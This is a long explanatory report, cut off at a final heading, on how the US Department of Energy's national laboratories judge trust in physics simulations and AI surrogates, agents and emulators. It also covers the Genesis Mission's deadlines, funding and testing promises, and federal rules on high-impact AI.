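# Safety, robustness and resilience requirements for AI in the US Department of Energy and its national laboratories

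## How the national laboratories use simulation and how they decide to trust it

The US Department of Energy is the cabinet department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons stockpile and funds a large share of its research on energy and physics. It dates from 1977, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *U.S. Department of Energy* describes its dual mission as energy security and nuclear security. The department manages 17 national laboratories, which grew out of government research spending in the Second World War, according to its own history. A program office in the department oversees each laboratory. The Office of Science oversees ten, from single-purpose Fermilab to broad laboratories such as Argonne, according to the department's *Office of Science National Laboratories*. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which Congress created inside the department in 2000, oversees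 the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

The laboratories house some of the fastest computers in the world. In the November 2026 edition of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking, El Capitan at Livermore came second, Frontier at Oak Ridge third and Aurora at Argonne fourth, behind a Chinese machine (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). On the ranking's standard test, El Capitan reaches 1.809 exaflops (quintillion calculations a second), Frontier 1.353 and Aurora 1.012 (James, *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, 2026).

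Physics simulation has long been a main use of supercomputers, and AI now does part of it. The Department of Energy's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023), which pooled the laboratories' views, reported that AI was already used for control, for design and as a fast replacement for slow simulations, across national security, basic science and applied energy. The Genesis Mission, a federal program, aims to spread AI further through the laboratories' research. Some of the results inform decisions about reactors, power systems and public policy, so the laboratories need reasons to trust them. They already had a way of deciding when to trust a simulation, and most of the debate about AI is over how much of that method applies to AI.

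### Simulation in place of experiment

A physics simulation starts from equations for how something behaves, often conservation laws for mass, momentum and energy. Programmers divide space into small cells and time into short steps, and the computer finds an approximate solution for each cell at each step. Smaller cells generally give a better approximation but take more computing time.

Scientists and engineers use simulation when they cannot run the experiment. Atmospheric scientists have only one Earth to observe and cannot wait until 2100 to see how its climate changes, so they run models such as E3SM, the department's Earth system model. Nuclear engineers cannot destroy a power reactor to measure how hot the fuel gets without coolant, yet a nuclear facility's documented safety analysis, the formal record of its hazards and the controls on them, must cover accidents. Grid planners cannot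 cause a blackout to learn which equipment failures would cascade into one.

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) repeats an older engineer's remark that the whole reason for building a model was to predict cases where no experimental data could or would exist. A simulation is therefore most useful where there is the least data to check it against. It must agree with the available measurements, but somebody still has to argue from those measurements that its predictions hold for the case that matters.

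### The terms engineers use

*Verification* means checking that software correctly solves the intended equations or does the intended task. For a program that computes the temperature of a nuclear fuel rod, a tester might run a case simple enough to solve exactly by hand and compare the answers. *Validation* means checking the program's output against measurements of the real system, for a stated use. The tester might heat a rod fitted with thermocouples in a test rig and compare the measured temperatures with the computed ones. A program validated for normal operation needs separate validation for accidents.

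*Uncertainty quantification* means estimating how far a prediction may be from the truth, and why. For example, an analyst would report a temperature as "1,050 °C, give or take 90" rather than just "1,050 °C", and state how much of the 90 comes from variation between rods and how much from poor knowledge of the coolant flow.

Suppose a power grid control room uses a learned model to forecast demand. If a broken meter sends a reading of zero and the forecast stays usable, the model has *robustness*, meaning it performs acceptably when inputs are unusual, noisy or deliberately altered. *Resilience* is the whole system's ability to keep or quickly restore its essential function when any part fails, including the AI. If the forecasting model crashes and the operators switch within a minute to the older forecasting method, power keeps flowing. The older method is their *fallback*, the trusted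 method or safe state they use when they cannot rely on the AI. A grid can be resilient even if its model is fairly fragile, provided the fallback works.

*Assurance* is the evidence and argument that justify relying on a system for a stated use. For the fuel-rod program, it would include the test results, the comparison with the thermocouples, the *provenance* (the record of which data, models, software and decisions produced a result), and the reasoning that connects this evidence to a specific claim, such as that the program may set the alarm temperature on a particular reactor. Under a *graded approach*, engineers demand more evidence and stricter controls as the possible harm grows. A model that shortlists alloys for a laboratory to test needs much less evidence than one that sets the alarm, because its mistakes would waste only some bench time.

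### Four jobs for AI

"AI" covers several quite different things in the laboratories, and they go wrong differently.

A *surrogate* is a learned model that reproduces the output of a slower physics simulation. Giacomini and Díez (2026), in *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems*, write the task as

$$x(\mu) \approx S(\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the list of inputs, $x$ the output of the full model and $S$ the surrogate. The developer has to choose what kind of function $S$ is and also what "≈" means, since a fit can be close on average and poor at the one point that matters. An *emulator* is a surrogate that steps a whole simulated system, such as the atmosphere, forward in time. Surrogates pay off when an analysis needs thousands of runs, as uncertainty quantification usually does. There is a catch in this, because the surrogate that makes the uncertainty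 analysis affordable brings in an uncertainty of its own. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, add that it also hides how the inputs drive the physical response.

A *hybrid model* is a physics simulation in which a neural network replaces one or more components. Jakeman and colleagues include both networks that supply a first guess to an iterative equation solver and networks that replace a piece of the physics, such as part of a radiation calculation. A bad first guess normally just makes the solver take longer, because it keeps iterating until it meets its tolerance, but an error in the physics changes the answer and propagates through the rest of the simulation.

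The other two jobs are mostly done by language models. A drafting tool produces text or code for a person to review, such as a chapter of a safety document, and the danger is that the reviewer will miss a fluently written mistake. An *agent* plans steps and carries them out with software or equipment, so it can act on a mistake before anyone has reviewed it. *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) covers both uses. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, wrote the report for the department and urged it to evaluate the capabilities and risks of agents for its core work, and to explore self-driving laboratories. The committee wanted people to keep oversight, partly because AI systems can fail in ways a human probably never would.

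### What the weapons laboratories learned

The department faced its hardest decisions about trusting simulation in its nuclear weapons work. A moratorium on nuclear explosive tests took effect in 1992, but the next year Congress and the President directed the department to preserve its weapons expertise. Through the Stockpile Stewardship Program, the department began using computer models and small experiments in place of full tests. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories must tell the Secretary of Energy in writing whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, and whether they think testing needs to resume.

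In 2001 the laboratories began to organize this judgment with a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties*. Eardley (2005), who led a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, explained that the method is needed because the moratorium rules out direct experimental verification. The method divides a weapon's operation into a series of "gates", each a threshold that some quantity must clear for the next stage to succeed. For each gate, analysts estimate the margin $M$, the distance between the expected value and the threshold, and the total uncertainty $U$ in those two values, then examine the ratio $M/U$.

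The National Academies evaluated the method in 2009 at the request of Congress and illustrated it with a detonator that needs 100 volts to fire. Tests show that this threshold varies by up to 5 volts. Engineers design a firing system that delivers 150 volts, with a variation of up to 10 volts. The margin is therefore 50 volts, the uncertainty is 15 volts (10 + 5), and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3.3. A ratio far above 1 justifies high confidence, but engineers need to examine the system carefully if the ratio is not much above 1.

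Simply adding the uncertainties is fine for a detonator, but the committee warned that it may not be valid for a complex system, where the uncertainties can be statistical. In *Ideas underlying quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU)*, Pilch and Trucano (2006) insisted on separating uncertainty that comes from chance, such as variation in manufacture, from uncertainty that comes from ignorance, such as a missing piece of physics. More research can reduce the uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but it will not reduce the variation between manufactured parts.

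For most gates in a real warhead, nobody can measure $M$ and $U$ as directly as with a detonator. The values come largely from simulation codes that the laboratories developed over some 65 years and adjusted to match selected test data. Test crews rarely fired a device near the threshold of failure, so the archive of old tests has little data where the method depends on it most. The National Academies still judged the framework sound and valuable and wanted the laboratories to use it more. They also found that the list of gates and margins was incomplete, that the treatment of uncertainty needed a broader effort, and that the framework depended on expert judgment. A senior manager at Sandia told them that uncertainty quantification was a goal at that point, "not a reality". Any $M/U$ seems to call for similar caution, because the ratio looks like a measurement but $U$ includes only the uncertainties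 that somebody thought to include.

Sandia's other contribution addresses that weakness indirectly, by grading the simulation work that produced the number. In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007) "flatly reject" the claim, which they had heard from colleagues, that a simulation with more detailed physics must predict better. Their model scores a simulation effort from 0 to 3 on each of six elements.

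| Element | Level 0 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Convenience and judgment | The system "as built", down to gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and materials | Unknown or fully empirical | All physics-based, with little need for calibration |
| Code verification | Minimal testing | Observed convergence rates for all important algorithms |
| Solution verification | Numerical error unknown or large | Numerical error small on all important outputs |
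| Validation | Few or no comparisons with measurements | Comparisons at conditions directly relevant to the use |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | Single runs, no uncertainties | Chance and ignorance kept apart, comprehensive analysis |

Level 3 also requires independent peer review in every row. The scoring sheet applies the graded approach, with higher levels for higher-stakes uses. Level 0 suits early scoping studies, and level 1 suits design support. Level 2 is for simulations that help to qualify a high-consequence system, and level 3 is for decisions that rest on the simulation itself, such as certification.

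Validation and uncertainty can score at most two levels above the weaker of the two verification elements, because a comparison with experiment means little if a bug or a coarse grid may have produced the agreement. A higher score does not mean a more accurate prediction, although Oberkampf and colleagues found that users commonly read it that way. In their example, a team starts varying the strength of welded joints in its simulations and discovers a large effect. Its uncertainty score rises from 0 to 1 and the decision-maker can now see an existing risk, but the prediction is no more accurate.

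Scores from the predictive capability maturity model depend on who gives them. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, describe the tool as a way of eliciting expert opinion. Sandia has used it mainly for simulations of nuclear weapons.

### What a learned model changes

These practices developed around programs that solve equations. A neural network is instead fitted to examples. The developer collects examples of inputs and outputs, chooses the network's size and shape, and runs an optimization routine that adjusts its weights until its outputs match the examples. Jakeman, of Sandia, and colleagues, who build on the 2007 model, call conventional simulation deductive and machine learning inductive. The relations that a network captures need not be causal.

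The first difficulty with neural networks is verifying them. To test an equation-solving code, a tester chooses a solution, works out a problem that has that solution, runs the code on the problem with finer and finer cells, and checks that the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts. If halving the cell size should cut the error to a quarter but only cuts it to a half, the code may have a bug, or the cells may still be too coarse. For most neural networks, theory predicts no such rate. There is no general method for refining a network as one refines a grid, because nobody can say how much wider or deeper it should become as the data grow. The error also tends to level off even without a bug, because the optimization has settled on a solution that is only locally the best.

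Developers usually score a trained network on data held back from training. Jakeman and colleagues consider this insufficient, because one score does not show how the error changes with more data or a larger model. Until the theory improves, they want developers to retrain the network on different samples and from different random starting points, and to report how much the error varies. They also suggest generating artificial data from a network with known weights to see whether training recovers the right answer. These tests are sensible but weaker than a convergence study, because a network can give consistent results each time it is retrained and still be wrong.

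On the 2007 scale, Oberkampf and colleagues put "fully empirical" models, which rest entirely on statistical fits to experimental data, at level 0 for physics. A surrogate fitted to simulation output does not quite fit that description, but it is hardly physics-based in their sense. Level 3 for code verification requires observed convergence rates, which most networks cannot supply in any meaningful form. If either verification element stays at 0, validation cannot rise above 2, however good the match with experiment. Read literally, the scale would keep a purely learned model out of the decisions level 3 is meant for. Perhaps the scale suits equation solvers and needs rewriting for learned models, but then someone has to specify what other evidence would serve the same purpose.

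An advantage of a surrogate is that a developer can still run the original simulation on the same inputs and compare the results. This is probably the best check available, but it takes the computing time that the surrogate was meant to save, so it will cover only a limited number of points.

Dependence on training data also introduces more ordinary faults. Some simulation runs crash because the calculation becomes unstable for certain inputs. If the developer drops the failed runs, the training set lacks examples for those inputs, quite possibly around the most extreme conditions. Low-fidelity simulations need less computation and so can supply more examples, but they also bias the network. Mean squared error, the usual training target, penalizes high and low predictions equally, even though the dangerous error for a reactor temperature is predicting too low. Jakeman and colleagues suggest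 an asymmetric penalty where large events matter.

Then there is extrapolation. Inputs are *out-of-distribution* when they are unlike the data on which a model was trained, and a simple kind of surrogate shows what can happen there. Giacomini and Díez describe radial basis functions, in which the prediction is a weighted sum over the training points $\mu_i$:

$$S(\mu) = \sum_i w_i\, \phi(|\mu - \mu_i|), \qquad \phi(r) = e^{-\varepsilon^2 r^2}.$$

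The surrogate reproduces the data exactly at each training point. Every term shrinks quickly with distance from the training points, and $\phi$ is about 0.0001 where $\varepsilon r = 3$. Far from all of them, the surrogate returns roughly zero, whatever the true value is. An engineer would notice a fuel temperature of zero, but a neural network may return a smooth and plausible number outside its training data, and nothing in that number distinguishes it from a good one. An emulator has a further problem, since each step takes the previous output as its input. A small error can push the simulated state a little outside the training data, where the next error may be larger.

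Some methods attach an error bar to each prediction. Jakeman and colleagues warn that one such estimate is typically not enough, because learned models add two sources of error to the usual ones: *sampling error*, from a finite and perhaps noisy training set, and *optimization error*, from training that stops short of the best solution. Error from a wrong model structure is hard to estimate even for conventional codes. Researchers have made some progress in estimating it under extrapolation for hybrids, which wrap reliable equations around a less reliable component, but purely learned models, they say, still need significant research. This supports using hybrids only if the equations around the network are in fact reliable.

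The word "validation" adds to the difficulty because it has different meanings in machine learning and engineering. In machine learning, *cross-validation* means estimating accuracy on data that resemble the training data. In engineering, validation means comparing a model's predictions with independent measurements to judge whether the model is good enough for a particular purpose. Jakeman and colleagues sketch how engineering validation would work for a model of a glacier in Greenland. The modelers would calibrate on the speed of the ice surface, validate on recent changes in the line where the ice lifts off its bed, and only then predict the loss of ice by 2100. At each stage the conditions get harder and the data scarcer. An excellent cross-validation score for a neural network does not complete any of these stages.

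The 16 recommendations from Jakeman and colleagues cover model development from start to finish. Developers should state the model's purpose and intended conditions before building it, verify it on idealized and then realistic problems, validate it against requirements specific to its purpose, and quantify every source of uncertainty. They should also document data and tuning, release code, and compare the model with the best conventional method. The choice of comparison matters. Jakeman and colleagues cite a review by McGreivy and Hakim of machine learning for fluid equations, in which 79% of 76 papers claimed superiority over a weak baseline and about 95% of 232 abstracts reported only positive results. A laboratory that chooses a surrogate based on published speedups should expect some of those speedups to be smaller in practice.

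Deciding whether to trust a model is even harder for language models and other *foundation models*, which are very large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that methods analogous to those for checking traditional simulations either do not exist for foundation models or do not apply to them directly, and asked the department to lead in developing some. They also expected AI to increase the need for physical experiments, because in high-stakes uses only an experiment can settle whether a prediction holds.

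### An illustrative margin

A surrogate's errors can affect a safety judgment by changing the ratio of margin to uncertainty. Suppose a reactor component must stay below 1,204 °C and a conventional simulation predicts a peak of 1,050 °C. The margin is 154 °C. If the total uncertainty is 90 °C, the ratio is 154/90, or about 1.7.

Now a surrogate replaces the simulation and gives the same prediction, with an error of its own of 60 °C. If that error is independent of the others, the two combine in quadrature, as the square root of the sum of their squares:

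$$U = \sqrt{90^2 + 60^2} \approx 108.$$

The ratio falls to 1.4, assuming the two uncertainties are independent. If the analyst had simply added them, as in the detonator example, $U$ would be 150 and the ratio barely above 1. A surrogate trained on data from the same simulation may well share some of that simulation's errors, so the analyst needs to justify assuming independence.

Suppose the surrogate's predictions in this range are also 80 °C too low because its training data contained few very hot cases, and nobody knows about the error. The best estimate should be 1,130 °C, so the true margin is 74 °C and the true ratio is 0.7.

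| Case | Margin (°C) | Uncertainty (°C) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional simulation | 154 | 90 | 1.7 |
| Surrogate with independent error of 60 | 154 | 108 | 1.4 |
| Same surrogate with a hidden bias of 80 | 74 | 108 | 0.7 |

An uncertainty of 108 °C around 1,130 °C extends to 1,238 °C, well over the limit. The analyst, who does not know about the bias, would still report 1.4. Retraining on the same data might not reveal the bias, because each new network would be trained without the same hot cases. A few runs of the original simulation near the predicted peak would probably reveal it.

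## The Genesis Mission and the federal rules that bind it

Extra runs of a slow simulation take computing time and delay results, so a laboratory is more likely to do them if required to. Many of the current demands on the laboratories' AI work come from the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The department's stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. In 2024, under President Biden, the department had proposed another AI program, FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology).

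### The executive order

The White House's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Secretary of Energy carries out the mission within the department, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission.

The Secretary must build and run the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that gives researchers access to supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific datasets, simulation tools and AI models. The platform must include foundation models for particular scientific fields, AI agents that explore designs and automate work, and tools for autonomous experiments and manufacturing.

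Most of the order's safeguards concern security. The platform must meet federal requirements on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside collaborators must follow uniform standards for handling data, including export controls, and the department must vet everyone who seeks access. These rules may keep a foreign intelligence service from accessing a reactor model, but complying with them would not reveal errors in the model's predictions, such as temperatures that are 80 °C too low.

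Two provisions come closer to assurance. One required the Secretary to identify the mission's first data and models, with provenance tracking. The other required a review of robotic laboratories, including the technical and operational standards they need. The order does not require anyone to validate a model, estimate its uncertainty or keep a fallback. The Secretary's annual report to the President must cover the state of the platform, links between the laboratories, users, research results, partnerships and any further authority the mission needs. The report does not have to cover errors or accidents.

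Officials had a deadline for showing that the platform worked, but none for showing that its models were reliable. An order that launches a research program may not be the natural place for such detail, and this one leaves existing law in force.

### Which deadlines the department met

The order's deadlines run from the day the President signed it.

| Due | Duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | Send the White House at least 20 research challenges | Department published 26 on February 12 |
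| February 22 | Identify available computing resources | Order requires no publication |
| March 24 | Identify first data and models, and plan how to add outside data securely | Order requires no publication |
| July 22 | Review robotic laboratories | Order requires no publication |
| August 21 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | Demonstrations in June and July |
| November 24 | Report to the President | Order requires no publication |

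*DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) gives February 12 as the date for the challenges, which is within the 90 days that the order allowed for the department to draft the list and the White House to review it. Four of the other duties produce internal documents, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the department met those deadlines. As the deadlines for the cybersecurity plan and the platform approached, an official promised results "on an ongoing basis", according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*.

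The platform deadline was the most visible. On June 24 the NNSA (2026), the department's nuclear weapons agency, announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle its engineers developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. It called the vehicle the platform's "first tangible demonstration". On July 22 the department showed the platform itself at a summit in Washington, in a pre-recorded video that came after several delays. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that some of the audience were a little let down and others were impressed. The director of Savannah River National Laboratory looked forward to using the platform "as it emerges", which suggests it was still some way from complete.

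The order asks the Secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability on one challenge, so the department probably met the deadline weeks early. Neither demonstration is much evidence of how often the platform's models are wrong, although a flight test gives engineers measurements to compare with their predictions.

The data are further behind. In November 2026, Gil said that making existing datasets usable for AI still required "a huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). That work matters for reliability as well as speed, because a network trained on badly labeled measurements will reproduce the labeling errors.

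### The speed targets

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes each of its 26 challenges in about a page, covering the problem, a proposed use of AI, and the expected benefit. Some entries set numerical targets for speed or cost. Most also mention safeguards, but in much less precise terms.

| Challenge | Speed or cost target | Safeguards mentioned |
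|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Schedules at least 2 times faster, operating costs more than 50% lower | People in the loop, "explainable" AI |
| Power grid | Decisions 20 to 100 times faster, cost and reliability at least 10% better | Testbeds, "validated" tools |
| Nuclear emergencies | From detection to response in hours instead of days | Red-teaming, auditable human approval, risk estimates with uncertainties |
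| Plutonium purification | Months of development in days | Scientists review the best options |
| New materials | Months to a few years to reach the market, instead of many years to decades | "Interpretable, trustworthy" systems |

The entry on nuclear emergencies is the most specific about safeguards. It calls for rigorous red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and for a record of each human approval. The reactor entry covers design, licensing, manufacture, construction and operation, but does not state which schedule AI should halve or from what starting point.

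The grid target is just as hard to interpret, because it covers planning, the connection of new power plants, operations and security. Cutting a two-year connection study to a week would be a speedup of about 100, and engineers would still have time to check the result. At the same speedup, a control-room decision that now takes ten minutes would take six seconds, too little time for an operator to review it seriously. Human review is therefore a plausible safeguard for the study but a weak one for the control room, which would need automatic limits and a fallback.

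Another entry, on materials for nuclear weapons, proposes using sensors and AI to detect and correct faults during production, which would "significantly reduce the need for extensive qualification testing". (Qualification is the formal demonstration that a material or part meets its requirements.) Software would also assemble the qualification documents. There is a reasonable case for reducing testing this way, since monitoring every part as it is made can reveal more than testing a few finished ones. But engineers would first have to validate the fault detector with the kind of tests the program is meant to reduce. It would be safer to run the detector alongside the tests for a while and drop tests only where the detector has a record of catching the same faults.

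Speed is compatible with reliability, since fast surrogates also make a thorough uncertainty analysis practical. The risk is that managers will count the hours saved and treat the time needed for checking as a delay.

### Projects and partners

Soon after the order, in December 2025, the department announced more than $320 million to begin building the platform, including a cloud service to host models and data (insideHPC, *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*, 2025). In March 2026 it offered $293 million for research on 21 of the challenges and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks.

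The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 winners. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4. The largest award, $60 million over three years, is for delivering nuclear facilities faster and more safely while cutting their operating costs. Most of the July projects were small first-phase efforts. FedScoop reported that the department expected to announce the remaining larger ones by mid-September.

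The Department of Energy announced new Genesis Mission awards on October 8 (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). It named 12 second-phase projects, worth $159 million in total, and added six first-phase projects. Under these awards, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will develop a system to run particle accelerators autonomously, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin of SPARC, its fusion demonstration device. A *digital twin* is a model of a particular physical system that engineers keep up to date with measurements from that system. "Super intelligence" is the department's new term for what it called AI in July, and it does not indicate how capable or reliable a particular model is.

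By the mission's first anniversary, its portfolio had reached 297 projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The number of challenges had grown from 26 to 33, and 20 federal agencies were taking part. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) had reported more than 15 agencies in July.

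Companies lead few projects, but they supply much of the computing and model access that the projects use. In July the Department of Energy (2026) valued partners' commitments at more than $800 million. By November the figure was $2.5 billion, including computing, access to models and other support, and the consortium of partners had grown from about 40 organizations to about 70. Researchers reach commercial models through the platform's Model Access Gateway, advertised in the July video with the words "No waiting on procurement".

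Avoiding procurement saves time, but it also removes a point at which somebody can ask a vendor for test results. The companies contribute in the hope of future revenue (Host, 2026, *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*). A laboratory therefore has good reason to run its own evaluations of donated models.

### What the department has promised to test

*Genesis Mission Models Team*, an April 2026 fact sheet from the Department of Energy, contains the mission's broadest commitment on reliability. The models team, which draws on experts from all 17 laboratories, has committed to creating "open tools and benchmarks" to test each model's robustness, generalizability, scientific validity and safety. It also promises a searchable repository in which each model, agent and dataset has a card, a short document that describes the item and its limits.

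The fact sheet, the executive order and the July announcement of the first projects name no benchmark, set no pass mark and report no test result. The reactor and grid challenges have numbers for speed but no limit on error. The fact sheet also promises "high-assurance agents" without defining high assurance, so a laboratory cannot yet use the phrase to decide whether an agent is good enough for a given job.

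A laboratory that uses a model will still need its own evidence for that use, even if the benchmarks are good and the model has a high score in the repository. Developers can test robustness and generalizability (performance on cases unlike the training data) on a computer, but scientific validity requires measurements of the real system. Safety also depends on whether the people who use the output have a working fallback.

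One of the funded projects gives an idea of how much testing might be necessary. GridFM 2.0, which Brookhaven National Laboratory leads, aims to simulate up to a billion power grid scenarios in 24 hours, or about 11,600 a second. Suppose planners pick $n$ of the scenarios at random, rerun them with a conventional method and find no mistakes. If the tool is wrong in a fraction $p$ of scenarios, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the planners cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

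$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Even if a thousand checks found no errors, the error rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%, or three million wrong scenarios in a billion. To lower that limit to one in a million, planners would need to check about three million scenarios with conventional runs and find no errors. Concentrating the checks on dangerous scenarios would be more efficient, and many errors would be harmless anyway. But the word "validated" means little without the number of checks the developers made and the cases they covered.

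Testing is even harder for the commercial language models behind the gateway. The models team is building its agents on "frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry", and companies usually let outsiders query such models but not examine their weights or training data. Without that access, a laboratory cannot tell whether a question is out-of-distribution, or whether the model scored well on a benchmark because the answers were in its training data. The vendor may also update the model, and earlier test results would then apply only to the old version.

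With closed models, the department would have to develop the checking methods the National Academies asked for without seeing most of what it is checking. It can ask vendors to keep a fixed version available and give notice of changes, and can log every question and answer. These measures would preserve provenance but would not show why a model fails.

In August 2026 the department began seeking input from researchers and companies on building open-weight models (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). A laboratory can keep a copy of an open-weight model, rerun old tests on the same version and examine its internal workings. This is a considerable advantage for safety work, and possibly worth some loss of capability. However, open weights do not reveal the training data, so the department would also need to publish the data, or at least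 keep a full record of it.

### The general rules on high-impact AI

The department must also follow general federal rules on AI. The main one is memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains. Agencies must prioritize AI that is safe, secure and resilient, and must apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact" AI.

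According to a summary by the consulting firm ML Strategies, AI is high-impact if its output is the basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, privacy, access to housing or credit, and human health and safety. Agencies must test such AI before deploying it and complete an impact assessment. If the AI does not perform well enough, OMB requires a plan to stop using it until it complies. If an agency cannot properly reduce the risks, it must permanently stop using the AI.

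This definition depends on how the output is used, not on the type of model. A surrogate that shortlists alloys is unlikely to qualify, while one that sets a reactor alarm probably would. Classification is harder when a model's use changes over time. A team might build a surrogate for a research paper, another team might borrow it for a design study, and an analyst might later cite that study in a safety document. Each could honestly describe the work as research, even though the output has become part of a safety decision. The definition works in such cases only if someone reviews a model's status whenever its use changes.

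The duty to test before deployment also does not specify whether a score on held-back data is enough or whether the agency needs validation in the engineering sense. The duty to stop depends on having a fallback, because an operator can switch off a failing model quickly only if the older method still works and people still know how to use it. A laboratory that has let its conventional simulation lapse to save money no longer has that fallback.

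The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) has one section on determining which AI uses are high-impact and another on ending uses that do not comply. The first is less than a page long, so officials will have to use a good deal of judgment. FedScoop found only about 20 agency compliance plans after the September 2025 deadline, and agencies differed widely in how they were handling high-impact uses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, had published a strategy but no compliance plan.

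As the memorandum requires, the department also publishes a list of its AI uses, the *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*. A separate spreadsheet groups uses into categories and estimates the number of software licenses in each. The public can learn from the inventory that a use exists and question how the department classified it, but an entry is not evidence that the system works.

The Department of Energy (2025) published a separate policy for text-generating tools in December 2025. It covers governance, everyday use and high-impact uses, and makes the chief AI officer responsible for AI governance. The director of Naval Reactors, who is responsible for the reactors in the Navy's ships and submarines, applies the policy to that program "as deemed appropriate", according to the department. This discretion makes sense for a program with its own strict engineering rules, but it also means that one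 of the department's most safety-critical programs need not handle AI the same way as the rest.

### Priorities and money

Critics of the mission object mainly to the administration's cuts elsewhere. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official under President Biden, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis belongs within a larger federal research portfolio and cannot substitute for other agencies' work. Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, expressed enthusiasm for the mission but warned that cuts at the department would harm it. She pointed to canceled grants, dismissed scientists and a proposed 7% cut to the Office of Science, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. The journalist Adrian Cho found similar worries among observers of the department, one of whom said, "We can't abandon the rest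 of science."

Gil rejects part of this criticism. In Zhang's interview *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), he disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. But he told Wilkinson that funding limits the scale of the mission's impact, and he has spent months making the case to Congress. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he said that for the mission to last, it needs more money for research and a bipartisan law making it permanent.

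Both chambers of Congress rejected the administration's $1.2 billion request for the department's new AI and quantum office, according to Wilkinson. A Senate committee's draft would instead allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. In early December 2026, the department was still operating at the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on December 11.

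The administration's request would also reduce the evidence available for checking AI. AIP reported that the request would cut Earth system modeling by 76% and direct what remained toward AI and Genesis. It would end most atmospheric research and, in fiscal year 2027, close the Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility, a network of observatories that measures clouds, radiation and other conditions. Yet the mission's challenge on water supply proposes surrogates trained partly on the department's atmospheric observations. If the observatories closed, developers could still train models on the old measurements, but they would lose a source of new ones for validating the predictions.

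## AI emulators of the department's Earth system model

The Energy Exascale Earth System Model (E3SM) is the department's climate model. It couples physics simulations of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice, and its most detailed version runs on the exascale machines at the national laboratories. Scientists need many runs because weather is chaotic, and they cannot tell a real signal from chance with a single run. Physics models are slow, so the project has turned to emulators.

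According to E3SM's *Decadal Vision (2026–2035)*, the project will spend the next decade building a "trustworthy hybrid physics–AI system" that predicts conditions from three months to ten years ahead. Forecasts of river flow could help dam operators decide when to release water, and forecasts of temperature, wind and cloud could help utilities plan for supply and demand. The project also aims to predict the likelihood of storms, cold spells and heat waves, because extreme weather causes most power outages.

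Weather models that learn purely from data forecast well up to two weeks ahead, but on longer timescales observations are sparse and the events that matter are rare. ERA5, the record most of these models train on, starts in 1940 and so contains fewer than 90 winters. The E3SM project therefore plans to use physics where it represents the important processes well, and AI to speed up and extend the simulations. Emulators would supply very large *ensembles* of runs. Other AI tools would replace components inside the model, estimate its starting state from observations, tune its parameters, automate routine work and search its output for patterns.

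In November 2025, the E3SM project announced a pilot study in which it committed to releasing emulators alongside each physics model and to supporting an AI-enabled version 4 with "clear evidence" of performance and readiness (E3SM, 2025). Some of that evidence now exists. The plan includes a dashboard of performance metrics for each release but does not specify what score would make the system trustworthy.

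### How an emulator steps forward

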